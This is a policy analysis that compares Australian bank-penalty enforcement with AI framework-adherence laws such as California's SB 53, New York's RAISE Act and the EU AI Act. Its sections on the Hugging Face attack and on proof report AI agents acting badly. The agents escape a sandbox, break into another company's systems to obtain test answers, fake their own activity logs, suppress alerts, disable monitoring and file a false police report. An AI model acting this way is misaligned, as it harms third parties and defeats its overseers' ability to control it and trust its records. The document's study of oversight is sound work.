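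The evidence that large banks have reoffended is more worrying. ASIC has brought 11 civil penalty proceedings against ANZ since 2016. Some concerned conduct that began decades ago, so the total partly reflects ASIC catching up with old problems. ANZ's trading is harder to explain that way. ANZ paid a A$10 million penalty in 2017 for attempted unconscionable conduct over the bank bill rate. In 2023, despite that penalty and the royal commission, it acted unconscionably while managing a A$14 billion sale of government bonds. The court ordered it to pay A$80 million for the later conduct, about three times ASIC's highest estimate of what the trading cost the government.

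Banks also made the same mistakes as one another over practices for which ASIC had not yet sued them. ANZ, NAB and Westpac have all paid penalties for failing to respond properly to customers who asked for help with their debts. ANZ's A$250 million also included A$35 million for failing to refund fees charged to the estates of thousands of dead customers, a practice that the royal commission's hearings had given banks ample warning about.

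None of this proves that litigation fails to deter. Banks might have behaved worse without it, and the largest penalties are too recent to have had much effect. If a case takes about five years, most cases about conduct after the record year of 2025–26 will not be decided until the 2030s.

The chance of getting caught may also have fallen at first. ASIC began 229 investigations in 2014–15 but only 107 in 2021–22, the year of the earlier penalty record. The Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank, told the Senate that the likelihood of being caught prevents more crime than the size of the penalty. If so, the first increase in penalties may have deterred less misconduct than it seemed to. ASIC launched more than 250 investigations in 2025–26, which should help if it can complete them.

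Good evidence of deterrence would require a measure of misconduct that does not depend on what ASIC happens to find or what firms choose to report. Every two years, ASIC could take a random sample of accounts at every large bank, check whether the bank had charged the right fees and answered hardship requests on time, and publish the error rates. It could then compare practices that had led it to sue one bank with similar practices that had led to no lawsuits. Suppose ASIC sued one bank over its handling of hardship requests, and the error rate for those requests fell from 3 to 1 per cent at the other banks while the rate for other kinds of request stayed at 3 per cent. The lawsuit would be a plausible reason for the improvement, particularly if the fall came soon after the judgment and no new rule or software explained it.

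ASIC already does some of the necessary checking. Its review of fees paid by low-income customers began with four banks and later covered 21, and ASIC found the problem across the country. But it began the review where it expected to find harm, which is a sensible way to get refunds but a much less useful way to estimate how often banks break the law.

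## Laws that require AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks

A framework-adherence law requires an AI developer to publish and follow its own safety framework. In the framework, the developer explains how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. California has had such a law since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has similar duties for the most capable models, but it sets the basic obligations itself. No court has yet ruled on whether a developer broke its framework. When California sued OpenAI over a safety failure in November 2026, it relied on older, more general laws.

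### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a broader bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than US$500 million in the previous year.

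A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the precautions the developer will then take, its use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around the controls on it. With each new model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

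The framework only has to cover catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than US$1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

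A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to US$1 million per violation, according to a Senate analysis published by the California Legislature. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. Legislators had reduced the maximum from US$10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. For the smallest company covered, US$1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A developer that skipped a promised test on four models might be liable for one violation or four. ASIC received less than half the penalty it wanted in the bank bill case because of a similar question about how to count violations.

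SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But legislators dropped contractors from the protection, and Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments that reduced the number of people who qualify, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Who is protected matters because the people who ran a company's internal tests are often the only ones who know whether it kept its promises about testing.

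### New York and the federal government

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended Act closely follows SB 53, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Polk, another law firm, summarised it as requiring large developers to implement, publish and adhere to a framework. The amendments adopted California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties from US$10 million to US$1 million for a first violation, and from US$30 million to US$3 million for later ones.

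New York's law differs most in giving a regulator a continuing role. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to make rules and enforce the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could use those powers to demand more detail than a developer would choose to give. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

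The federal government has opposed this kind of state legislation. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The law firm Skadden warned that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act (*New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). However, an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Eleven months later California was still putting SB 53 into practice, and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a guide to doing so, *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026).

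### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act covers more models than California's law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). Article 55 requires the providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, though the Act gave providers two more years for models already on the market. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine providers.

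A provider can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. A signatory to the code's safety chapter promises to write a safety and security framework, carry it out and give it to the Commission's AI Office. It has to publish only a summary, and only where that helps reduce systemic risk.

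A signatory that departs from its framework does not automatically break the Act, but it loses its simplest way of showing that it complies with Article 55. A company that never signed must satisfy Article 55 by other means. Providers therefore partly write their own duty under European law, but they cannot escape the statutory obligation by writing an undemanding framework.

The maximum fine is also much larger. If *T* is the provider's worldwide annual turnover, then:

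maximum fine = the greater of €15 million and 3% of *T*

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion.

### The laws compared

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | European Union: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties 2 August 2025, fines 2 August 2026 |
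| What must the developer publish? | Its framework, and a report with each new model | Its framework and other risk documents | Code signatories: summaries where needed, with the full framework going to the AI Office |
| Is breaking the framework itself a breach? | Yes | Yes | Not automatically |
| Who can sue or fine? | Attorney General | Attorney General, with enforcement powers for the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
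| Maximum penalty | US$1 million per violation | US$1 million for a first violation, US$3 million for later ones | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with no amount set per violation |
| What must it report? | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, and summaries of internal-use risks | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Serious incidents without undue delay, and within 2 to 15 days under the code |
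| Are whistleblowers protected? | Yes, but only some employees | Only by the state's general labour law | Yes, by the EU's whistleblower directive |
| Can private parties sue under the law? | Only whistleblowers, over retaliation | No | The Act gives no such right |

New York's 72-hour limit appears in Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), an AI-written news report.

### Writing one's own duty

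A firm must follow a duty as Parliament worded it, but SB 53 lets the developer choose most of the wording of its own obligations. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, but the Act sets no minimum standard for the approach. For example, a developer must explain how it uses outside assessors, but it can decide how many to hire, how much time to give them and whether their objections can delay a release.

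*Trust but Verify* gives the reasons for this design. Developers have much of the technical expertise, and AI changes so quickly that a legislature could easily require the wrong precautions. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies some means of checking it. A framework can also be more precise than a statute, because the people who write it know how the company's tests work.

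The weakness of these laws is that a developer that promises more can be penalised for more. Two published commitments show how a developer can choose between promises that are easy to check and promises that are hard to check. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anyone can check from the dates of the reports whether Anthropic has kept that promise. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI released a model with high capability in a dangerous field. To prove a breach, the Attorney General would have to show how much risk remained and persuade a judge that it was too much.

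A commitment to adequate safeguards is vaguer than a commitment to publish risk reports on time, but it is more important, because a company could publish every report on time and still release a model with poor safeguards. If penalties lead developers to prefer commitments about dates and documents, their frameworks may become less useful even as they become easier to enforce.

A developer may also choose which of its promises the law covers. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If Anthropic published a risk report late, it might breach that policy without breaching SB 53.

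The developer can also rewrite its framework without anyone's approval. SB 53 requires it to review the framework at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Suppose a framework gives outside assessors two weeks with each model. On 1 March the company reduces this to one week, and on 10 March it releases a model that the assessors had for eight days. If it waits until 31 March to publish the change, as the law allows, the release would look like a breach to everyone outside the company for three weeks, and a court might have to decide which version applied.

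Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if they approached certain red lines, according to an index by the non-profit Future of Life Institute cited in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 requires a developer to justify such a change publicly, which may embarrass it, but does not require the justification to be good.

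The Act's ban on false statements limits this freedom a little. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk or whether it follows its framework. A company with a vague framework could still break the law by claiming to have taken precautions it had not taken. It has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

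### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high. The Midas Project argued that, under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

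OpenAI denied any breach. It said the framework required those safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. The Midas Project replied that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that an alleged violation was "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 required only that a company adopt a voluntary plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it.

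The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". It has not publicly brought a case over the release.

This dispute would have been a good test of the law. The two sides disagreed about the meaning of a document that OpenAI wrote, and OpenAI gave its interpretation when it already had a model to release. If a court accepted a developer's own account of what it had meant, ambiguity would protect the developer. If the court instead adopted an informed outsider's reading, developers would have a reason to write more clearly or promise less. OpenAI's answer also depended on a factual claim about autonomy, which the Attorney General could hardly challenge without access to the company's tests.

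### The Hugging Face attack

A much more serious incident followed in July, while OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. KQED reported that the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They apparently reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, might have the test answers, and they broke into its systems with the help of stolen credentials.

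Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. California alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only days later, when Hugging Face told it. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 AI agents took part and gained access to five customer datasets.

SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Three of the Act's four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm: a theft of model weights that kills or injures someone, a loss of control that does so, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The attack injured nobody and caused far less than US$1 billion of damage.

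The fourth kind requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The Act excludes such deception only when it occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit" it. KQED reported that the Act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The incident may still have fallen outside the category, because exploiting a software flaw is not obviously the same as deceiving the developer.

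The reporting rules do not settle whether OpenAI followed its framework. A framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, but a developer could break its promises about those risks without causing a reportable incident. The public also has no easy way to learn what developers report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

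Wiener first told KQED that he still thought the law was strong. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that by September he was calling the law's failure to cover the attack a mistake. OpenAI itself asked for a stricter law, an unusual request from a company, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

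The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could both bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. These changes would probably cover the Hugging Face attack, but not an agent that filed a false police report, as an Anthropic model did in Philadelphia, because filing a report need not bypass any security controls. In November, *Trust but Verify* still listed better incident reporting among the improvements California needed.

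### Investigations and lawsuits under older laws

State attorneys general reacted quickly to the attack, using laws they already had. On 3 August a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI and told it to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Later that month Alabama began an investigation under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws, and issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

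California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had already planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", as Hirst and Hossain noted in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. In September his office opened a formal investigation into the attack, and at the end of the month it served OpenAI with a subpoena, which it announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

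California Attorney General Bonta sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco on 16 November. The front page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what a framework-adherence law prohibits.

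According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press).

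The Unfair Competition Law suits the case in some respects. It covers misleading statements and unfair practices whether or not anyone faced a catastrophic risk, and Bonta can ask a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits. But the penalty he seeks is only US$2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two entities, the maximum would be US$400,000, less than half of what one breach of SB 53 could cost. The total could be enormous if the judge instead counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled.

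Private groups have also sued under this statute. In November the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The groups argue that these developers have no reliable way to control their systems, and they rely heavily on the companies' own warnings about catastrophe. They ask for court orders because private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties under this law. They must first show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, which may be difficult because their main complaint is about harm that has not happened yet.

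## Which Australian lessons carry over to AI framework laws

No court has yet decided a case under a framework-adherence law, so most of the comparison with Australia is inference. Suppose a developer called Brackwater earns as much as OpenAI and promises in its published framework to complete a biological-weapons test before every release. The test has 200 tasks, which measure whether a model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. With a rival about to launch, Brackwater releases a new model after only 120 tasks. It finishes the other 80 a fortnight later and finds nothing alarming. California's Attorney General then learns what happened.

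### Three ways to deal with the unfinished test

The Attorney General's office could settle the matter privately by writing to Brackwater and accepting its promise to finish every future test before release. If the office learns of the problem early enough, a letter might get the last 80 tasks done sooner than a lawsuit would, which probably matters more to the public than a penalty. But Brackwater would not have to admit or pay anything, and other developers would never hear of the exchange, so it couldn't deter them or teach them anything.

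A formal agreement is stronger than a letter, and California already had one with OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Bonta signed the binding agreement when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025. It required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The agreement did not prevent the attack, though nobody can say how OpenAI would have behaved without it. Like an Australian enforceable undertaking, it bound the company without a court deciding how much security was enough.

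A consent case would achieve more. Brackwater admits that it broke its framework by releasing the model with 80 tasks unfinished, and agrees to pay, say, US$600,000. The breach becomes public, and other developers learn that stopping at 120 tasks was not enough. They don't learn whether 195 would have been enough, or whether a minor update counts as a release, because neither side needed a ruling on those points. They also learn the size of the penalty, which may not deter a company that expects to gain millions by launching early. American companies often settle government lawsuits without admitting wrongdoing, so the Attorney General would have to insist on an admission.

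In a contested suit, Brackwater might argue that it had "completed" the test once it had run enough tasks for a reliable result. The Attorney General would reply that an ordinary reader would expect it to have run all 200. A judge would have to choose between these readings, and the trial might reveal internal messages about why the company launched when it did. Its executives may fear that disclosure more than the penalty. But if the case took five years, ASIC's average, Brackwater would have replaced the model several times before the judgment. The Attorney General might also lose, and developers would then learn that a promise to complete a test commits them to little.

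The case would at least be easier to prove than ASIC's case over the Commonwealth Bank's account fees. Because Brackwater promised a particular result, the Attorney General would have to show only what the promise meant and that the company broke it, not what a reasonable developer would have done.

The Australian lesson that agreements leave a duty's meaning open therefore applies to AI, but other firms may learn less from a judgment than they would in Australia. All Australian licensees owe the fairness duty in the same words, so a ruling against one bank helps the others understand their own obligations. Brackwater's rivals wrote different frameworks and may never have promised this test. They would learn more from rulings on questions common to every framework, such as whether a court should read a framework as its developer does or as an informed outsider would, and whether finishing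 a test late reduces the breach. California would do well to choose early cases that raise those questions.

### How large a penalty would matter?

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about US$50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. For a company of that size, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is

US$1 million ÷ US$50 billion = 0.002% of a year's revenue

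Brackwater takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes. AAI's infringement notices, Hayne's example of a trivial sanction, were proportionally larger, at about 0.01 per cent of the relevant premiums. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that the amount depends on the severity of the violation, so Brackwater might also pay less than the maximum. A judge might not consider it very severe to finish a test late if the test found nothing.

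Suppose that launching two weeks early brings Brackwater US$140 million in extra sales, of which US$14 million is profit. A penalty of US$1 million would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught, though that could change if a judge counted more than one violation.

| How a judge might count | Violations | Maximum penalty | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the release | 1 | US$1 million | 0.002% |
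| One for the release and one for a misleading report about the test | 2 | US$2 million | 0.004% |
| One for each day until Brackwater finished the test | 14 | US$14 million | 0.028% |
| One for each unfinished task | 80 | US$80 million | 0.16% |

Only the last count produces a maximum larger than the gain. Even that maximum would deter Brackwater only if the company thought it had more than a 17.5 per cent chance of paying the full amount. A judge could go further and count every user who relied on a misleading report. With a million such users, the maximum would be US$1 trillion, or twenty years of Brackwater's revenue, and no judge would impose it. As with Australia's very high maximums for banks, the maximum would be little help in deciding what the company should pay.

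In the bank bill case, Justice Beach refused to count Westpac's trades individually because ASIC had run its trial on each day's total. If California wanted to treat each unfinished task as a violation, it would be wise to plead and prove the case that way from the start.

Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for a company with Brackwater's revenue would be about US$1.5 billion, or 1,500 times one SB 53 penalty. Even a 1 per cent chance of paying that fine would outweigh the US$14 million gain. The lesson that a duty needs a serious penalty therefore carries over almost unchanged, but California has mostly not followed it.

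Publicity may deter some violations that penalties do not. Anthropic was registering shares for public sale in November 2026, and a company in that position would not want to explain to investors why it had skipped a safety test. But a developer can weigh bad publicity against the benefits of an early launch, just as it can weigh penalties, and those benefits include attracting investors.

### Who would report the breach?

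Hayne expected many of ASIC's cases to begin with a breach report from the firm, since licensees must report significant breaches. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but an unfinished test that harms nobody does not count as one, so Brackwater would not have to tell the state that it had broken its framework.

The company would have to publish a report with the new model, summarising its risk assessments. If it wrote that it had finished 120 of 200 tasks, the Attorney General would have his first piece of evidence. If it wrote only that it had "conducted" the test, outsiders might never suspect that the test was unfinished. The company could also redact parts of what it published. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* lists trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security among the permitted reasons for redaction. The state might then depend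 on an employee coming forward, and SB 53 would not protect a contractor who had helped run the test.

State officials have already run into this problem. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. The news site Mission Local, which reported both remarks, also noted that SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits of safety practices, which SB 53 does not require.

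OpenAI let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate the attack, but it limited the investigation. According to Mission Local, they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. Their work revealed a good deal about what the agents had done, but a prosecutor trying to prove that OpenAI broke a promise about safeguards would need that missing assessment.

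California could copy Australia more closely by requiring a developer to report any significant breach of its own framework within, say, 15 days. The report would not win a case by itself, as APRA learned when it relied on IOOF's documents without proving the facts behind them. But the facts of an unfinished test are simple, and Brackwater would know them before anyone else.

Other developers would learn little from the reports the state already receives. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of critical safety incidents, but the law firm ZwillGen notes that the information will be anonymised and aggregated. A summary might show that several developers had lost control of models, but not which precaution had failed. Hayne made a similar complaint about undertakings that left the market unsure whether the conduct was wrongful.

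### Keeping enforcers apart from supervisors

Hayne wanted ASIC's enforcement staff to have no routine contact with the firms they might sue. California goes further by dividing the work between two agencies. Developers send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, while the Attorney General, whose lawyers do not supervise AI companies day to day, decides whether to sue. This somewhat resembles the separate civil enforcement agency that Hayne proposed as a fallback. The separation is incomplete, since Attorney General Bonta had negotiated OpenAI's restructuring agreement before he investigated the company.

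The EU has given both jobs to the European Commission. Developers that sign the Code of Practice send their full frameworks to its AI Office, and the Commission can fine them. Officials who had discussed Brackwater's biological test with its staff for a year would probably notice quickly that 80 tasks were missing. But they might also have come to trust the people who ran it, and accept that 120 were enough. If Hayne's lesson applies, the Commission should leave the decision about a fine to staff who took no part in those discussions.

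The Attorney General is more likely to know too little about Brackwater than to be too friendly with it. His office has planned to hire its own technologists, but it would still need an investigation to learn what a supervisor might already know. New York's Department of Financial Services may fall in between, because it can both make rules and enforce them.

Separate offices won't entirely prevent capture, because few people understand frontier AI and they often change employers. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's guide, had one writer who has since joined Anthropic, another who has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser who has gone to OpenAI. None of this is improper, and California needs such people. But Hayne's solution, keeping enforcement staff out of meetings with banks, is less effective when the staff may have worked for the company or may hope to.

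### Fewer firms and nobody to repay

ASIC chooses its cases from thousands of licensees, while SB 53's main duties cover only a handful of developers. The Attorney General's office could read every framework and compare it with every model report. This could make detection much more likely than it is for ASIC, which would partly compensate for the small penalty. But with so few firms there will be few cases, so case law will grow slowly. Australian judges have been interpreting "efficiently, honestly and fairly" since the 1980s and still disagree about whether it is one standard or three. With so few possible defendants, almost any company the state sues can also complain, as OpenAI did, that the state has singled it out.

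Refunds were the best argument for negotiated outcomes in Australia. Bank customers had lost money, and a settlement often returned it sooner than a judgment would. Brackwater owes nobody a refund, so California has less to gain by settling quickly. The Hugging Face attack had an identifiable victim, but most of the possible cost is spread more widely. The California Attorney General's Office argues in its complaint that governments, businesses and members of the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. A court would find it very hard to divide that cost into individual refunds.

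The lack of refunds also makes deterrence harder. Brackwater keeps its US$14 million even if it is caught, whereas a bank would have to return its fees, so the penalty is the only deterrent. A judge may also question why the case matters if nobody was hurt, much as Justice Perram remarked that ASIC had sued Westpac without alleging any irresponsible lending. The Attorney General would need to explain that the test was meant to find a danger before anyone was hurt, and that when Brackwater released the model, it did not know the results of the last 80 tasks would be reassuring.

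Proof is straightforward in this example because anyone with the records can count to 120. It is much harder if a framework commits the developer to "sufficient" safeguards. Experts would have to testify about how the model behaved and what a careful developer would have done, and the records themselves may be unreliable. Mission Local reports that agents involved in the Hugging Face attack faked parts of their own activity logs. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems, or on prompts, to monitor or restrain models during testing. Boone notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

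Australian banks kept poor records, but their fee systems did not hide their own mistakes. An AI system might, so a prosecutor may first have to prove that its logs are accurate. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI, which would help prosecutors check those logs.

### Stopping a model before it does harm

A penalty comes after the event, which may be too late for the risks these laws address. The complaint by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and other groups cites a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. No developer could pay for harm on that scale, and increasing a penalty has no further effect once a company cannot pay, as with the failed broker Union Standard.

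Framework-adherence laws partly answer this by letting the state act on a missed precaution before anyone is hurt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to be able to intervene earlier still. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The legislation would also limit how fast AI can be used to improve itself, control the pace of frontier development, and include a power to block risky training, although Amodei opposes a general pause.

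Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for officials to have the power to "block or deter" the release of any model with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe. Politico later obtained a confidential draft of the company's proposed bill. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft bill's threshold for blocking a model is more than US$1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk.

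If a regulator could block a release until Brackwater had finished all 200 tasks, the company would gain nothing by stopping at 120. But under the draft's threshold, the government might have to show that the model threatened more than 50 people before it could block the release, which is what the unfinished test was supposed to find out. The power would work better if missing evidence were itself grounds for blocking a release.

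Commonwealth Financial Planning's undertaking to ASIC is a small Australian precedent. The company had to stop charging ongoing fees as soon as it could not give ASIC the required assurance. ASIC did not first have to prove that the company was still overcharging. A similar rule for AI could suspend a release whenever a developer had not completed a test it had promised. The regulator would only have to check whether the test was finished, not judge how dangerous the model was.

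Blocking training is harder, because officials would have to judge a model that does not exist yet. If they are wrong, they delay something useful, and nobody can easily show afterwards what the delay prevented. Evaluators inside the companies would give officials better information, and would have noticed Brackwater's missing tasks. But these evaluators would also have regular contact with the firm, which worried Hayne when ASIC began sending supervisors into the major banks.

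Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposal has met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Stanton (2026) thought in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that its prospects might improve when Democrats took control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House could still resist. Until Congress acts, penalties and court orders under state law are the main tools available in the United States.

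### Would developers promise less?

Strict enforcement could make frameworks worse. After paying a penalty, Brackwater's lawyers would probably advise it to replace its promise to complete the test before every release with a statement that it "will conduct appropriate evaluations". If the company again stopped at 120 tasks, the Attorney General would have to prove that a 120-task evaluation was not appropriate. Outsiders would know less about what the company did. Its safety staff would also lose a clear rule to cite when a manager wanted to launch early, which may be the most useful thing a framework provides.

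The penalty would also fall on the wrong company. Brackwater ran more than half of a serious test, while a rival whose framework never promised one could release an untested model without breaking a commitment. Developers watching the case might reasonably conclude that Brackwater's mistake was promising the test.

Australian banks could not escape in this way, because they could not rewrite section 912A. In the IOOF case, Justice Jagot held that breaking the company's conflicts policy would not by itself breach the trustees' covenants. A trustee could therefore write an ambitious policy without adding much to its legal risk. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer violates the law if it does not follow its own framework. The nearest Australian equivalent is Hayne's proposal to give statutory force to key promises in voluntary industry codes. That proposal could also have encouraged banks to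 promise less.

This objection is an inference from how SB 53 works, and nobody has yet shown that a developer weakened its framework for fear of a lawsuit. Before any court had enforced SB 53, the four leading developers that KQED named in July 2026 had already weakened or dropped their promises to pause. Competition can evidently erode commitments even without enforcement. But a firm that already wants to promise less could use legal risk as a convenient excuse.

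Larger penalties give developers more reason to avoid precise promises. Suppose Brackwater thinks a precise promise carries a 10 per cent chance of an accidental breach that draws the maximum penalty. Under SB 53 the expected cost is US$100,000, which is probably less than the promise is worth in trust from customers and recruits. If California adopted penalties on the EU's scale, the expected cost would be US$150 million, and Brackwater's lawyers would start deleting such promises. The problem is smaller in the EU, because a developer with a vague framework must still meet its duties under the AI Act. California therefore shouldn't raise its penalties much without also specifying in more detail what a framework must contain.

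*Trust but Verify* says that California still has to decide how detailed frameworks must be. The state could require every developer to name the tests it will run, define when each one is complete and say who may approve a release without it. Brackwater could still choose an easy test, but everyone could see that it had. The American Enterprise Institute argues that transparency suits AI because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good reason not to write a particular biological test into a statute, but a weaker reason not to make developers specify their own tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) credits SB 53 with holding developers to their commitments but says that "mere transparency is insufficient".

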